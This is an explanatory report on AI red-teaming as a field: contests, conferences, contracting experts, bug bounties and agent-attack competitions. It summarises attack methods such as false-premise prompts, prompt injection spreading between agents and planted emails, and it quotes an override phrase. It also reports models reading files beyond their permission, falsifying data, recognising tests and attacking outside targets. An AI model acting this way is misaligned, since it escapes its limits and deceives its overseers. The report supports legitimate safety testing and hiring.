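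Participants could easily get models to make false statements. ITPro Today reports success rates of 76% for bad arithmetic and 61% for invented geography, but only 20% for getting a model to excuse human rights violations. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 attempts. Asking a question with a false premise worked much better. One participant asked how the world economy was affected by Qatar being the biggest iron producer, and the chatbot described Qatar's large reserves of ore. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which excerpts the organisers' report, adds that requests for stories or role play also succeeded, but familiar scripts, such as asking the model to play a kindly grandmother, mostly failed. The best attacks therefore resembled ordinary use, and an innocent user could mislead a model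 in the same way.

The results can't show which company's model was safest, because the data carried no company names and the systems were not equivalent. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied products with extra filters. People from Cohere and Google, two of the companies tested, helped write the report, and every partner saw it before publication. The report describes its analysis as independent, but readers have reason to want an outside check.

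Participants also chose their own targets, which leaves gaps in coverage however large the crowd is. They held 2,350 conversations about the credit card number and only 191 about overcorrection, where a model treats a majority group worse to avoid bias against a minority. Showing overcorrection requires carefully comparing answers, which is hard to do in 50 minutes.

AI Village later criticised its own event in *Generative Red Team 3*, writing that the contest format led to no previously unknown flaws and that companies found the results of its early events hard to use at scale. Singh and colleagues object that the public could test only finished systems and had no say in how companies designed them. They still see such events as useful public education, which seems fair, since SeedAI brought 220 students from 18 states and Gillespie and colleagues note that even children with no programming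 knowledge could take part.

The scoreboard gave a recruiter only weak evidence. The winner had 21 of 24 submissions accepted, which shows skill, but the slides list winners only by username, and the contest rewarded quick single successes.

### Formal flaw reports in 2024

At the next year's event, participants had to show a pattern of bad answers instead of a single one, using a set of prompts and a count of the results. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* explains that a company can dismiss any single bad answer as a fluke, because no model is right every time. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a separate model that screens for harmful requests and answers. A finding counted as a flaw if it contradicted the model card, a document stating what the system was meant to do.

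According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 participants filed 200 reports over two days and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. A panel from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, judged whether each finding was important, well supported and inconsistent with the model card. The panel likened each judgement to a small peer review. It sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they contained a single example of a well-known failure.

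One participant, a security engineer, started by submitting single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the panel refused them. The panel then introduced $50 awards for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 awards for systematic flaws, but ended the $50 awards after the first day because people were mass-producing jailbreaks. The engineer was annoyed again, but after several conversations with the judges he learned to show that an attack worked in general. He won two $500 awards and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work. His winnings totaled $2,350, almost a third of the money paid out.

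Another participant, a policy researcher, found a flaw with very little attacking. According to the model card, OLMo suited all common uses, so the researcher asked it for legal advice and got some that was wrong or invented. The organisers changed the card to exclude legal advice.

The organisers had connected WildGuard in a more permissive way than they realised. When it detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, when it should have blocked the answer. Many reports therefore reflected this setup, which participants had not been told about. McGregor and colleagues also found that most participants targeted the safety filter and few looked for harmless answers that contradicted the card. They suspect the panel could handle the reports partly because the participants had such similar backgrounds.

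*Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), praised the stress on process and rigour. CSET was not a neutral observer, because one of its fellows, Colin Shea-Blymyer, had won the prize for best single submission, as he recounts in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. But the change was an improvement for employers, because a 2024 report shows how its author collected evidence and dealt with criticism, and the organisers had promised to publish every report and appeal.

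### Evaluations and agents in 2025 and 2026

For 2025, AI Village planned an event where people would attack the evaluations themselves. The organisers had noticed in 2024 that some of the evaluations behind the model card were faulty and could make a model look better than it was. They offered to pay for proof that an evaluation was incomplete or wrong. It is unclear whether the event took place. In September 2026 its web page still listed it as due to run online "in about a month", and AI Village's summary of the programme links to an announcement but no results.

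Other contests at DEF CON in 2025 were about using AI for security work. Google and Airbus ran one on collaboration between people and AI, which *Accelerating adoption of AI for cybersecurity at DEF CON 33* (Bursztein and Tishchenko, 2025) describes as a way to speed up everyday security tasks. Doing well in it is weak evidence that someone can attack a model.

In 2026, AI Village offered 34 research posters, six fireside chats, live deepfake demonstrations and 12 sessions on DEF CON's stages. Its programme lists no Generative Red Team. In the main contest, players attacked the targets only through an AI agent they had built.

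The posters were new, and their theme was attacks on agents. AI Village (2026) invited unfinished work, failed experiments and repeats of other people's studies, which conference talks rarely cover. One project in AI Village's *Poster Archive* tested whether a malicious instruction could spread from one agent to another through a shared channel such as Slack. In 21 of 26 tests, the instruction spread and the second agent misused a tool. Another team, from Red Hat, generated 31 attack scenarios for a customer-service agent from a single policy document. The retailer could contact either team.

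OpenAI had a booth at the same conference. Promptfoo's *Give Your Agents Less Agency* (2026) describes how staff from OpenAI's testing subsidiary scanned a deliberately vulnerable agent there. Their material included an example of an agent persuaded to issue a refund without approval. A small employer that recruits at DEF CON competes with companies that can pay far more.

Public red-teaming has continued elsewhere. Singapore's media and technology regulator ran its second challenge for Asia-Pacific languages and cultures (IMDA, 2026), and companies now run paid online contests year-round.

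### Other places where the field meets

CAMLIS, the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security, is a small annual meeting where people from companies and universities present machine learning work on security problems. It attracts people who know both fields, and employers find these people the hardest to hire. Much of the work uses models to detect attacks, so a speaker may have no experience in red-teaming AI systems.

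The main academic venues are IEEE SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning that began in 2023, and AISec, a workshop that has run alongside a large computer security conference since 2008. Both publish new, peer-reviewed research. Social scientists meet separately. For example, Zhang and colleagues planned a one-day workshop for 20 to 30 people at a 2024 conference on collaborative computing, to start a research network on AI red-teaming. Its organisers included staff from OpenAI and the head of Microsoft's AI red team.

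Black Hat is the commercial counterpart to DEF CON and takes place in Las Vegas the same week. Companies send staff to give talks, buy training and look at products. In *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026*, Rousseau (2026) counted 35 of that year's 121 talks as covering AI security, AI red-teaming or hacking with language models. Rousseau's employer, Straiker, sells AI security products, and her count includes both attacks on AI and attacks that use it. In *AI security skills gap widens across Black Hat USA*, Villamil (2026) reports that an analyst predicted in a broadcast from the event that organisations would need AI penetration testers. Such forecasts are common at trade shows and deserve less weight than counts of job postings.

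Practitioners have also started conferences, including Offensive AI Con in 2025 and [un]prompted in 2026. These suit people who attack or defend working systems and want to compare methods without writing an academic paper. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common web vulnerabilities, has a generative AI project whose volunteers write similar guidance for language models and agents. The project is free to join and open all year, so it may be the easiest place for someone outside the big technology centres to meet people in the field.

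Online jailbreaking groups are the least formal of these communities. AI Village recalls that as soon as ChatGPT came out, people formed forums, chat rooms and subreddits to break it. Members share prompts, get quick reactions, and judge a prompt by whether it works on the newest model.

DEF CON, the AI Village and Black Hat were all active in August 2026. For smaller conferences, a recruiter should check for a current programme before booking travel, because an old web page can stay online after its event has ended, as happened with the AI Village's 2025 plan.

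### Where the cultures clash

Hackers have good reasons to publish what they find. Before companies offered rewards for flaws, they were more likely to threaten the finder, and publicity was often the only way to get a flaw fixed. Publication also warns everyone who has built a product on the same model. But a working attack helps criminals until someone fixes the flaw, and many weaknesses in language models have no complete fix. The organisers of the 2023 event waited six months to publish, while those of the 2024 event planned to publish everything straight away. Delay makes sense when a company can still fix the flaw, but it helps less when the flaw is already well known. Staff and contractors often have no choice about publishing, since, as Zhang and colleagues observe, non-disclosure agreements hide much of the practice.

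People also disagree about whether to use real names. Researchers need papers under their own names to get a degree or a job, and public credit was the main reward for the medical-device hackers whose event served as a model for the AI Village's. A pseudonym protects someone whose employer dislikes hacking or who fears legal trouble, a risk that formal protections for testers only partly remove. It also lets a beginner fail in public without lasting embarrassment. An account with years of good reports can be better evidence of skill than a famous name on a paper with ten authors, if the applicant can prove they own the account.

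A live demonstration is persuasive because the audience can see the attack work. Sometimes one success is enough. If a planted email changes a customer's bank details even once, the retailer has to act. But a demonstration doesn't show how often an attack works or whether a repair has helped, and a speaker can leave out the failures. Researchers prefer measured results for this reason, though a precise success rate on an artificial task may be of little use to a company assessing its own product. The 2024 event showed that hackers can learn to produce such measurements. Getting academics to test realistic systems may be harder, because companies control access to them.

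Hacker meetings also move faster than peer review. A speaker can show an attack on a model released last month, while a journal or academic conference may take half a year to review a paper, by which time the company has probably replaced the model. But reviewers catch errors that an audience would miss, and they ask how the work compares with earlier research. Posters at the AI Village fall between the two, because presenters defend them in person but the village publishes them as submitted.

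Some of the friction is about what should be called "red-teaming". One security practitioner told Singh and colleagues that his community gets "really salty" when people apply the term to fairness and ethics.

### What each venue can show about a person

| Venue | What good work there can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| DEF CON contests | Ingenuity and persistence under time pressure | Careful records; judgement about a real business |
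| AI Village posters | Ability to explain an attack and answer questions about it | Whether anyone else has reproduced it |
| CAMLIS | Practical machine learning on security problems | Skill at attacking models |
| SaTML and AISec | Sound measurement and knowledge of earlier research | Skill with payment systems, logins and other ordinary software |
| Black Hat talks | A substantial finding, clearly presented | How much of the work colleagues did |
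| Offensive AI Con and [un]prompted | Recent practical experience | Standing over time, since both are so new |
| OWASP projects | Clear writing and reliable teamwork | Hands-on attack skill |
| Online jailbreaking groups | Familiarity with the newest models | Discretion, reporting and often identity |

A recruiter should start from the work and contact its author. The retailer can fill one job this way without sending anyone to Las Vegas. It could read the 2026 poster abstracts, pick the five most relevant to its own agent, and send each author a short message that names the poster, describes the job and gives the pay band. Authors who aren't interested may know someone who is. The retailer can write to a username, as long as it explains when it will need a legal name. It should never ask for an unpublished jailbreak to test a candidate, because anyone who shares another company's secrets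 may later share the retailer's.

An employer can learn more from several years of work than from a single prize. Shea-Blymyer won his award in 2024, and the 2026 programme lists him as co-author of a poster on improving red-teaming reports. This shows that his interest lasted and moved towards careful reporting. If the retailer hired only from such events, it would miss people who can't afford the trip, have signed confidentiality agreements or dislike performing, so it should also advertise normally.

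The best venue for a newcomer depends on what their record lacks. Someone with many clever jailbreaks needs to show they can work methodically, and could run one attack a few hundred times on their own test agent and submit the result as a poster, even if the attack mostly fails. A graduate student with published papers might learn more from a contest, where the target is a whole system and nobody has cleaned the data. People who know nobody in the field can volunteer at the AI Village or help with an OWASP document, and after a few months they will have colleagues who can vouch for them.

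## Contracting domain experts and freelance red teamers

A short contract may suit people a recruiter meets at conferences who already have jobs they like, or who know a subject the employer needs for only a few days. Frontier developers rely on such contracts to test for harms ranging from toxins to election fraud. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, written by Lama Ahmad and three colleagues in November 2024, describes the company's procedure step by step. Because OpenAI staff wrote it, the paper is better evidence of what the company intended than of how well the procedure worked.

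### Three labour markets

Developers invite some specialists individually, such as biologists, lawyers or linguists whose main job is elsewhere. In 2023 OpenAI tried to keep a standing list of them, which it announced as the *Red Teaming Network*. The call for applicants covered more than two dozen fields, from chemistry and child safety to finance and linguistics, and did not require experience with AI. Members could contribute as little as five hours a year. Applications closed on 1 December 2023, so the network is no longer a way into the field.

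Testing firms and institutes employ their own testers, and the developer deals with the organisation rather than with individual testers. OpenAI engaged four private red-teaming firms to look for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the report a developer publishes about a model's testing and safeguards. Several other organisations also tested the model, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the UK's AI Security Institute.

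Data-work companies such as Mercor, Scale AI and Surge recruit platform freelancers to write, test and grade material for AI developers. These freelancers usually work as independent contractors, one project at a time. Anthropic contracted participants from Mercor and a similar company, SepalAI, for a trial described in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or the four other developers it checked.

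| Market | Best suited to | Main drawback for the developer | Main drawback for the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited specialists | Judging whether an answer is correct and dangerous | They may be new to jailbreaking | A few hours of work a year |
| Firms and institutes | Repeated, technical attacks | The same people may test every model | The employer may need the developer's goodwill |
| Platform freelancers | Work that needs many people quickly | Someone else does the vetting | No promise of another project |

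### Choosing and vetting people

In the process Ahmad and colleagues describe, the developer starts by writing down what might go wrong in each area of testing, who would be harmed, and who or what would cause the harm. Its own staff choose the first areas because they have seen early test results, and outside testers then narrow or widen the selection. The choice depends on the product. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned about misinformation and bias.

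Recruitment has to start early. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Red Teaming* (2023) reports that OpenAI began approaching experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before the model's wider launch. For GPT-4o, a model that could listen and speak, OpenAI used more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries who together spoke 45 languages. They worked in four phases from early March to late June 2024. Only ten took part in the first phase, testing unfinished versions of the model. Starting small makes sense because a hundred people would otherwise report the same obvious faults.

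The 2023 network asked for proven expertise in a relevant field and no conflicts of interest. Avoiding conflicts is hard, since someone who knows both virology and AI may well have a research programme or a company that could benefit. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers see a model before their competitors do, which can give them an unfair lead in research or business. A developer can at least ask candidates to declare their interests, and can keep founders from testing models that their companies plan to build on.

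Vetting also has to keep out people who want the dangerous material for themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking of harmful biology answers and the logging needed to review them. Anthropic concluded that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for instance as a red teamer. A model it later ran over the affected conversations flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, so staff needed monitoring as well as contractors. A developer that hires through a vendor should check identities itself for any work on dangerous subjects, and should confirm that logging is on before testing starts.

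### Setting access and confidentiality

The version of the model that outsiders receive determines what they can find out. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four levels:

- An early version without safeguards shows raw abilities, but it can be awkward to use and may understate what the finished model can do.
- A version with some safeguards lets testers check whether the model refuses harmful requests.
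- A version with nearly all the safeguards also lets them attack the surrounding filters while there is still time for repairs.
- The released product shows exactly what users get, including the company's monitoring of accounts, but any flaw is already public.

Testers usually need more than one version of a model. For its work on GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio received a pre-release model, a version built not to refuse biology questions, and two versions with safeguards. One of OpenAI's own biology tests shows what can go wrong without a version that answers everything. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about laboratory know-how, below the expert mark of 80%, but it scored 90% if every refusal counted as a correct answer. A biologist who saw only the refusals would have had to guess whether the model reached the expert mark.

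Members of the 2023 network signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI warned that the work might remain confidential indefinitely. Members could still publish their own unrelated research. Some secrecy is reasonable, but an agreement can keep new jailbreaks and dangerous answers confidential while still letting testers say that the testing was too short or that the company ignored a finding.

### From a briefing to a reusable test

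Testers need to know what the model can do, which safeguards it has, which risks matter most and how to record what they find. OpenAI gives them open-ended instructions when it wants them to discover new problems, and fixed threats and report formats when it wants comparable data. A chat window encourages testers to behave like users, while API access lets them send the same attack hundreds of times. A typical record contains the prompt, the response, a category, and a severity rating with the tester's reasons for it.

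OpenAI then has to decide whether each finding breaks an existing policy, and sometimes no policy applies. During the GPT-4o tests, the model occasionally imitated the user's voice when answering. OpenAI treated this as both a fraud risk and a product fault, and built safeguards and a test to detect any departure from the approved voice.

Developers get lasting value from expensive experts by turning their findings into automated tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like those from its red teamers, then checked whether the system refused or safely rewrote each one.

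Experts can also write tests. For a later biology test, scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 laboratory procedures they had used, then invented three realistic mistakes for each, for a total of 156 questions. Twelve other experts answered the questions to provide a human baseline. The 80th-percentile expert scored 36.4%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%. OpenAI thinks the test may soon be too easy to be informative, so a developer should expect to pay for new questions regularly.

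### What system cards of 2026 disclose

OpenAI's GPT-4o card gave the number of people, languages and countries involved in outside testing. OpenAI's 2026 cards describe such testing more in terms of organisations and computing. The overview of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* mentions "expert humans and external testers" without saying how many there were, but reports more than 700,000 GPU hours for automated attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions nearly 200 early-access partners, but they gave feedback on real uses of the model, so they don't count as red teamers.

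According to the GPT-6 Astra card, the four private firms had what OpenAI calls grey-box access, meaning that they could see some of the system's inner workings, in this case which layer of safeguards had blocked an attack. Before anyone attacked the model, OpenAI also held a two-day workshop with 25 outside scientists and biosecurity experts on how its future models might help someone create a new pathogen, and surveyed 14 outside experts to set pass marks for several biology tests.

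Anthropic uses outsiders in similar ways. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covers internal and external red-teaming of the safeguards against hacking. An outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach, which Anthropic rated as low severity. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, mentions more than a dozen experts in the chemical and biological exercise. They gave the model's help a median rating of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved meaningful time but did not reliably produce new insights. Anthropic also asked outside experts to comment on the rules for which biology questions its filters block, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

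To judge external testing, a reader needs to know how many testers were in each group, what expertise they had, how many hours they spent, and how long before release they finished. Without these details, "external experts tested the model" could mean that a hundred people worked for six months or that two people worked for an afternoon.

### Pay and job security

OpenAI promised to pay members of its 2023 network for time spent on projects, but its call for members gave no rate. As a rough comparison, Anthropic's salary range for a product red teamer is about $154 to $195 an hour over a 2,080-hour year, before benefits and shares. A contractor who charges $150 an hour costs slightly less than the bottom of that range, and the developer stops paying when the project ends.

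For contractors, the number of paid hours matters more than the rate. At $150 an hour, a network member who worked five to ten hours a year would earn $750 to $1,500, which can supplement a professor's salary but is too little to live on. On platforms, unpaid time also lowers the effective rate. A freelancer who spends five unpaid hours on screening tests to win 20 hours of work at $60 an hour effectively earns $48 an hour. Before accepting a contract, freelancers should ask how many hours the client guarantees, whether training is paid, and what happens to submitted work if the project stops early. Payment by result, as in a bug bounty, shifts even more of the risk to the tester.

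### The labour critique

Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft compare red-teaming with content moderation on social media. Platforms first relied on their own engineers, who often underestimated the harm abusive posts did to women and minorities, and later moved much of the work to contractors with little job security. Gillespie and colleagues see AI companies following the same path. They cite an early Anthropic project in which several hundred untrained crowdworkers both provoked a chatbot into bad behaviour and judged how harmful its answers were.

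Gillespie and colleagues also ask whose values determine what counts as harm. Engineers may lack the necessary knowledge of language, history or law, and their company may not reward them for acquiring it. Outside experts could help, but Gillespie and colleagues write that companies often compensate them with prestige, free use of the model or job prospects. When the work goes to vendors overseas, it becomes harder to trace who is responsible for the workers. Even inviting people from marginalised groups can become exploitative if a company uses their experience and gives them little in return.

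Their essay presents observations, as they make clear, rather than a study of red teamers, so it can't show how common any of this is. The claim about pay is too broad for OpenAI, whose 2023 network promised money. The claim about vendors looks stronger now than when they wrote it, given Anthropic's use of Mercor and SepalAI and the scale of its contractor chats. But short contracts aren't bad for everyone. A virologist who advises a developer for two days has a career elsewhere, while someone who lives from one platform project to the next bears all the risk of a gap. The emotional strain that the essay also covers is probably harder on the second person, who can less easily refuse a task.

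Developers still have a good argument for hiring outsiders. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* presents "independent external experts" as a way to learn about real-world misuse and cultural differences. For example, OpenAI's red teamers found visual tricks that got sexual images past DALL-E's filters, in time for the company to fix the problem. Keeping the work in-house would have avoided precarious contracts, but it would have given the company fewer kinds of knowledge to draw on. The better answer to the critique is to pay for screening and training time, guarantee minimum hours, let people decline topics, and tell them what happened to their findings.

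### How independent are paid outsiders?

A developer that hires outside experts may still write the questions, choose the people, interpret their ratings and decide what to publish, so the result is not necessarily an outside assessment. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for basing its conclusion about chemical and biological (CB) risk too much on the judgement of a small number of experts, and for not asking a third party to make even a preliminary assessment of the model's abilities in these fields. Expert judgement is hard to avoid when automatic tests become too easy for models, but that makes a second opinion more useful.

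Another difficulty is that a firm hoping for repeat business has a reason not to embarrass its client. OpenAI values its long relationships with the private firms because the testers know its policies and improve their attacks from one model to the next. With GPT-6 Astra, the four firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to get past the policies without making the model much less capable. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and the company added protections against them. Its staff could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which helped them find weaknesses. The firms may also have tested the model after OpenAI had fixed some weaknesses. Their result is encouraging, but it depends on OpenAI's definition of success and on the access it gave them.

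Short access windows limit even organisations with a reputation for independence. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its reasoning at high volume for two of them. The model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task. But at the highest effort setting, it showed in about half the samples that it suspected a test. Apollo therefore concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction. More time might have let Apollo build tests that the model was less likely to recognise.

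The UK institute also ran out of time to complete its tests of whether monitors could catch the model misbehaving while it used tools. It found that in simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the rules explicitly banned it. The institute was still investigating whether the model acted this way only because it had guessed that the targets were fake.

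To its credit, OpenAI published both organisations' findings along with their complaints about time, but testers should not have to depend on a developer's goodwill. The contract could let the developer remove trade secrets and dangerous details from a report, but not change its conclusions, and could set a date after which the tester may publish. It should also fix the length of access in working days and extend it if the model arrives late. Governments can go further by requiring audits, but a voluntary contract can include all of these terms today.

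### A budget for twelve experts

At an illustrative rate of $150 an hour, hiring 12 experts for 20 hours each would cost a developer $36,000. More than 50 experts tested GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each, which would have cost roughly $75,000 to $300,000 at the same rate.

Fees are only part of the cost. If staff time costs $100 an hour, vetting and contracts take four staff hours per expert, and every two hours of testing need one hour of analysis, that adds 168 staff hours, or $16,800, for a total of $52,800. This example also assumes that each expert spends the first five hours learning the tools and reading the briefing.

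If the developer can afford twice the fees, it can double either the hours or the experts:

| Plan | Fees | Total cost | Useful testing hours | Chance of including the right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 experts, 20 hours | $36,000 | $52,800 | 180 | 46% |
| 12 experts, 40 hours | $72,000 | $100,800 | 420 | 46% |
| 24 experts, 20 hours | $72,000 | $105,600 | 360 | 71% |

The last column concerns a flaw that only one expert in 20 would recognise, such as an insult in a regional dialect. The chance that a group of n experts includes at least one such person is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, and working longer hours doesn't help if none of them speaks the dialect.

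Doubling each expert's hours buys more useful time for slightly less money, because nobody new has to learn the tools. Of the three plans, it is the only one that could uncover an attack needing 30 hours of work by one person. Adding experts gives a more precise result when that result is an average of personal ratings. If individual ratings on a four-point scale typically differ from the average by one point, the standard error is about 0.29 with 12 experts and 0.20 with 24. Giving the same 12 people more time may make each rating better informed, but it doesn't show whether another 12 would agree.

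A developer that doesn't yet know where the problems are could spend the money in two stages. It could hire 12 experts for 20 hours each, then give the four with the most promising leads another 60 hours each. Each stage costs $36,000 in fees, and the second needs no new vetting. If the first stage shows that a whole subject is missing from the group's expertise, the developer can spend the second $36,000 on new people instead.

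The retailer needs something much smaller. While it looks for its security engineer, it could hire one freelance tester for 40 hours. At the same rate, this would cost $6,000, which is less than half a month's salary for the permanent job. The retailer would give the tester the copy of its agent, with invented customers, that it built for job interviews, and ask them to find every way an incoming email could lead to a refund or a change of bank details. The contract should require the tester to hand over the attack emails and the script that sends them, so that the engineer can run the same tests later.

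## Running bug bounties and open red-teaming competitions

The retailer's freelance tester earns $6,000 for 40 hours of work even if every attack on the agent fails. In a bug bounty, the same person would earn nothing without a valid finding. A prize competition also pays for results, but it has an end date and usually ranks participants against each other.

### When to pay for findings

In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on many topics. Anthropic estimates that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None found a single method that worked for all ten, so nobody won the reward, according to *Anthropic offers $20,000 to whoever can jailbreak its new AI safety system*. At the $150 an hour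 used in the earlier budget, 3,000 hours would have cost $450,000. Anthropic still paid to run the programme, but participants took the risk of working without pay.

Paying for findings works best when outsiders can reach the target, many different approaches are worth trying, and the company can quickly check whether an attack succeeded. Paying for testers' time is better when the company needs a record of failed attacks, which bounty hunters have little reason to write up, or when the work needs secret access or expert judgement, such as deciding whether an answer to a biology question is correct.

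A company can offer bounties and also bring in an outside firm to test its systems. OpenAI raised its security bounties in November 2026 and, in the same week, announced a security sprint in which researchers from a firm called Cathedral would test its defences alongside OpenAI's own staff.

### Why security bounties left out jailbreaks

When OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023, it directed reports about model safety to a separate form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's explanation that such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". A programmer can fix a missing permission check and close the report, but a jailbreak may have hundreds of rewordings, and a company that paid for each would pay repeatedly for the same weakness.

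Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly distinguish vulnerabilities, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which are often part of a useful feature and need protections against large-scale exploitation. Google (2023) also declined to pay for harmful answers already available online.

Developers have since put classifiers around their models to block a few dangerous subjects. A bounty can now set a specific task, such as getting past the classifiers on every question in a list, and the developer can retrain them on the attacks that work. Anthropic reports that its first generation of these classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, so a jailbreak that still works is rare enough to be worth paying for. Some attacks on agents also resemble ordinary security flaws, because they have a victim and a visible effect. For example, a prompt injection can make an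 agent send someone's private mail to a stranger.

Most jailbreaks still earn nothing. OpenAI (2026) excludes them from the public safety bounty it launched in March, and gives rude language as an example of a result it won't pay for. Google's dedicated AI programme, announced in October 2025, excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. But Google pays for "rogue actions" by its AI products, so it apparently bases rewards on the damage an attack causes rather than the text that triggers it.

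### What the main programmes pay

| Programme | What earns a reward | Top reward | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A universal jailbreak on weapons topics | $25,000 | By invitation |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty, July 2026 | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Hijacked agents, leaked company secrets, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Public |
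| OpenAI security bounty, November 2026 | Conventional vulnerabilities | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Public |
| Google AI programme, October 2025 | Harmful actions, data theft and other security effects | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers | Public |

Microsoft opened a bounty program for its AI-powered Bing search in October 2023, with initial rewards of $2,000 to $15,000. Like Google's program, it mainly covered flaws that affected security.

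OpenAI's biology bounty has become narrower and better paid. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got answers to all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team that managed it with several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set five questions and covered the model in only one product. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the top reward. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement whether anyone had won before, so outsiders can't tell whether the old reward had failed to attract good people or the safeguards had held.

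The safety bounty pays much less than OpenAI's security bounty. Quinn, writing for the news site DIGIT, gives its maximum as $7,500, at a time when the security bounty already went up to $100,000. Someone who can find both kinds of flaw therefore has a good reason to look for conventional security flaws. The gap has since grown. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the midpoints of the security rewards more than quadrupled on average, though most critical flaws in core products still earn a base reward of no more than $30,000.

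Google's AI bug bounty pays up to $20,000 for rogue actions in flagship products, $15,000 for stealing sensitive data and $5,000 for model theft, according to Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*.

Anthropic has also started to take reports of hacking-related jailbreaks from the public, and security researchers can submit them through the bounty platform HackerOne. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) noted in June that someone had quickly bypassed the restrictions meant to stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks.

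### The 2025 agent competition and its successors

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan, a company that runs an online arena for attacking AI models, held a large red-teaming contest for AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools and a rule to break. In one, participants had to get a pharmaceutical sales agent to charge more for insulin than the law allowed. The organisers released new scenarios in four weekly waves and hid the names of the 22 models, which came from eight developers. An AI judge ruled on each submission, and participants could appeal its rulings to human experts from government institutes.

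The nearly 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes for total successes, speed and being first to break a model. Every model failed in every scenario. Indirect attacks that aimed at a forbidden action worked 36.8% of the time, compared with 4.2% for direct ones. More capable models were not consistently harder to break, and attacks that beat the most robust models tended to work on the others.

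Readers need to know the denominator to interpret a success rate. Dividing the contest's 62,000 successes by its 1.8 million attempts gives 3.4%, but the paper's overall rate is 12.7%, calculated per user session. A session can presumably contain several attempts. One model was also added late, when participants already had working attacks to try on it, which may have made it look weaker than it was.

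Gray Swan's next contest had 464 participants, 41 scenarios and a $40,000 prize pool. Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded more often against agents using tools such as email or home controls (4.8%) than against coding agents (2.5%). Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts until the end, so a longer contest would probably have found more.

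The contest has since become a series. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. In November, the report described a three-week public bounty for indirect prompt injection against production agents, which Reflection was sponsoring with other developers. The bounty should be a more realistic test because the organisers of the 464-person contest had asked some vendors to turn off their models' usual protective filters. A low success rate in the new bounty could therefore reflect better filters even if the models had not improved.

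### Who earns the money

The prize pools of the two Gray Swan contests both work out at about $86 per participant, but few participants earn that much. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a later version of its classifiers to the public for a week. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats, and four teams shared the entire $55,000, so nearly all participants earned nothing. The average was $162 each, or roughly $10 an hour if people spent as long as in the earlier test, about 16 hours.

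Skill is also concentrated among a few people. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios, and four people wrote all the attacks in four of those groups.

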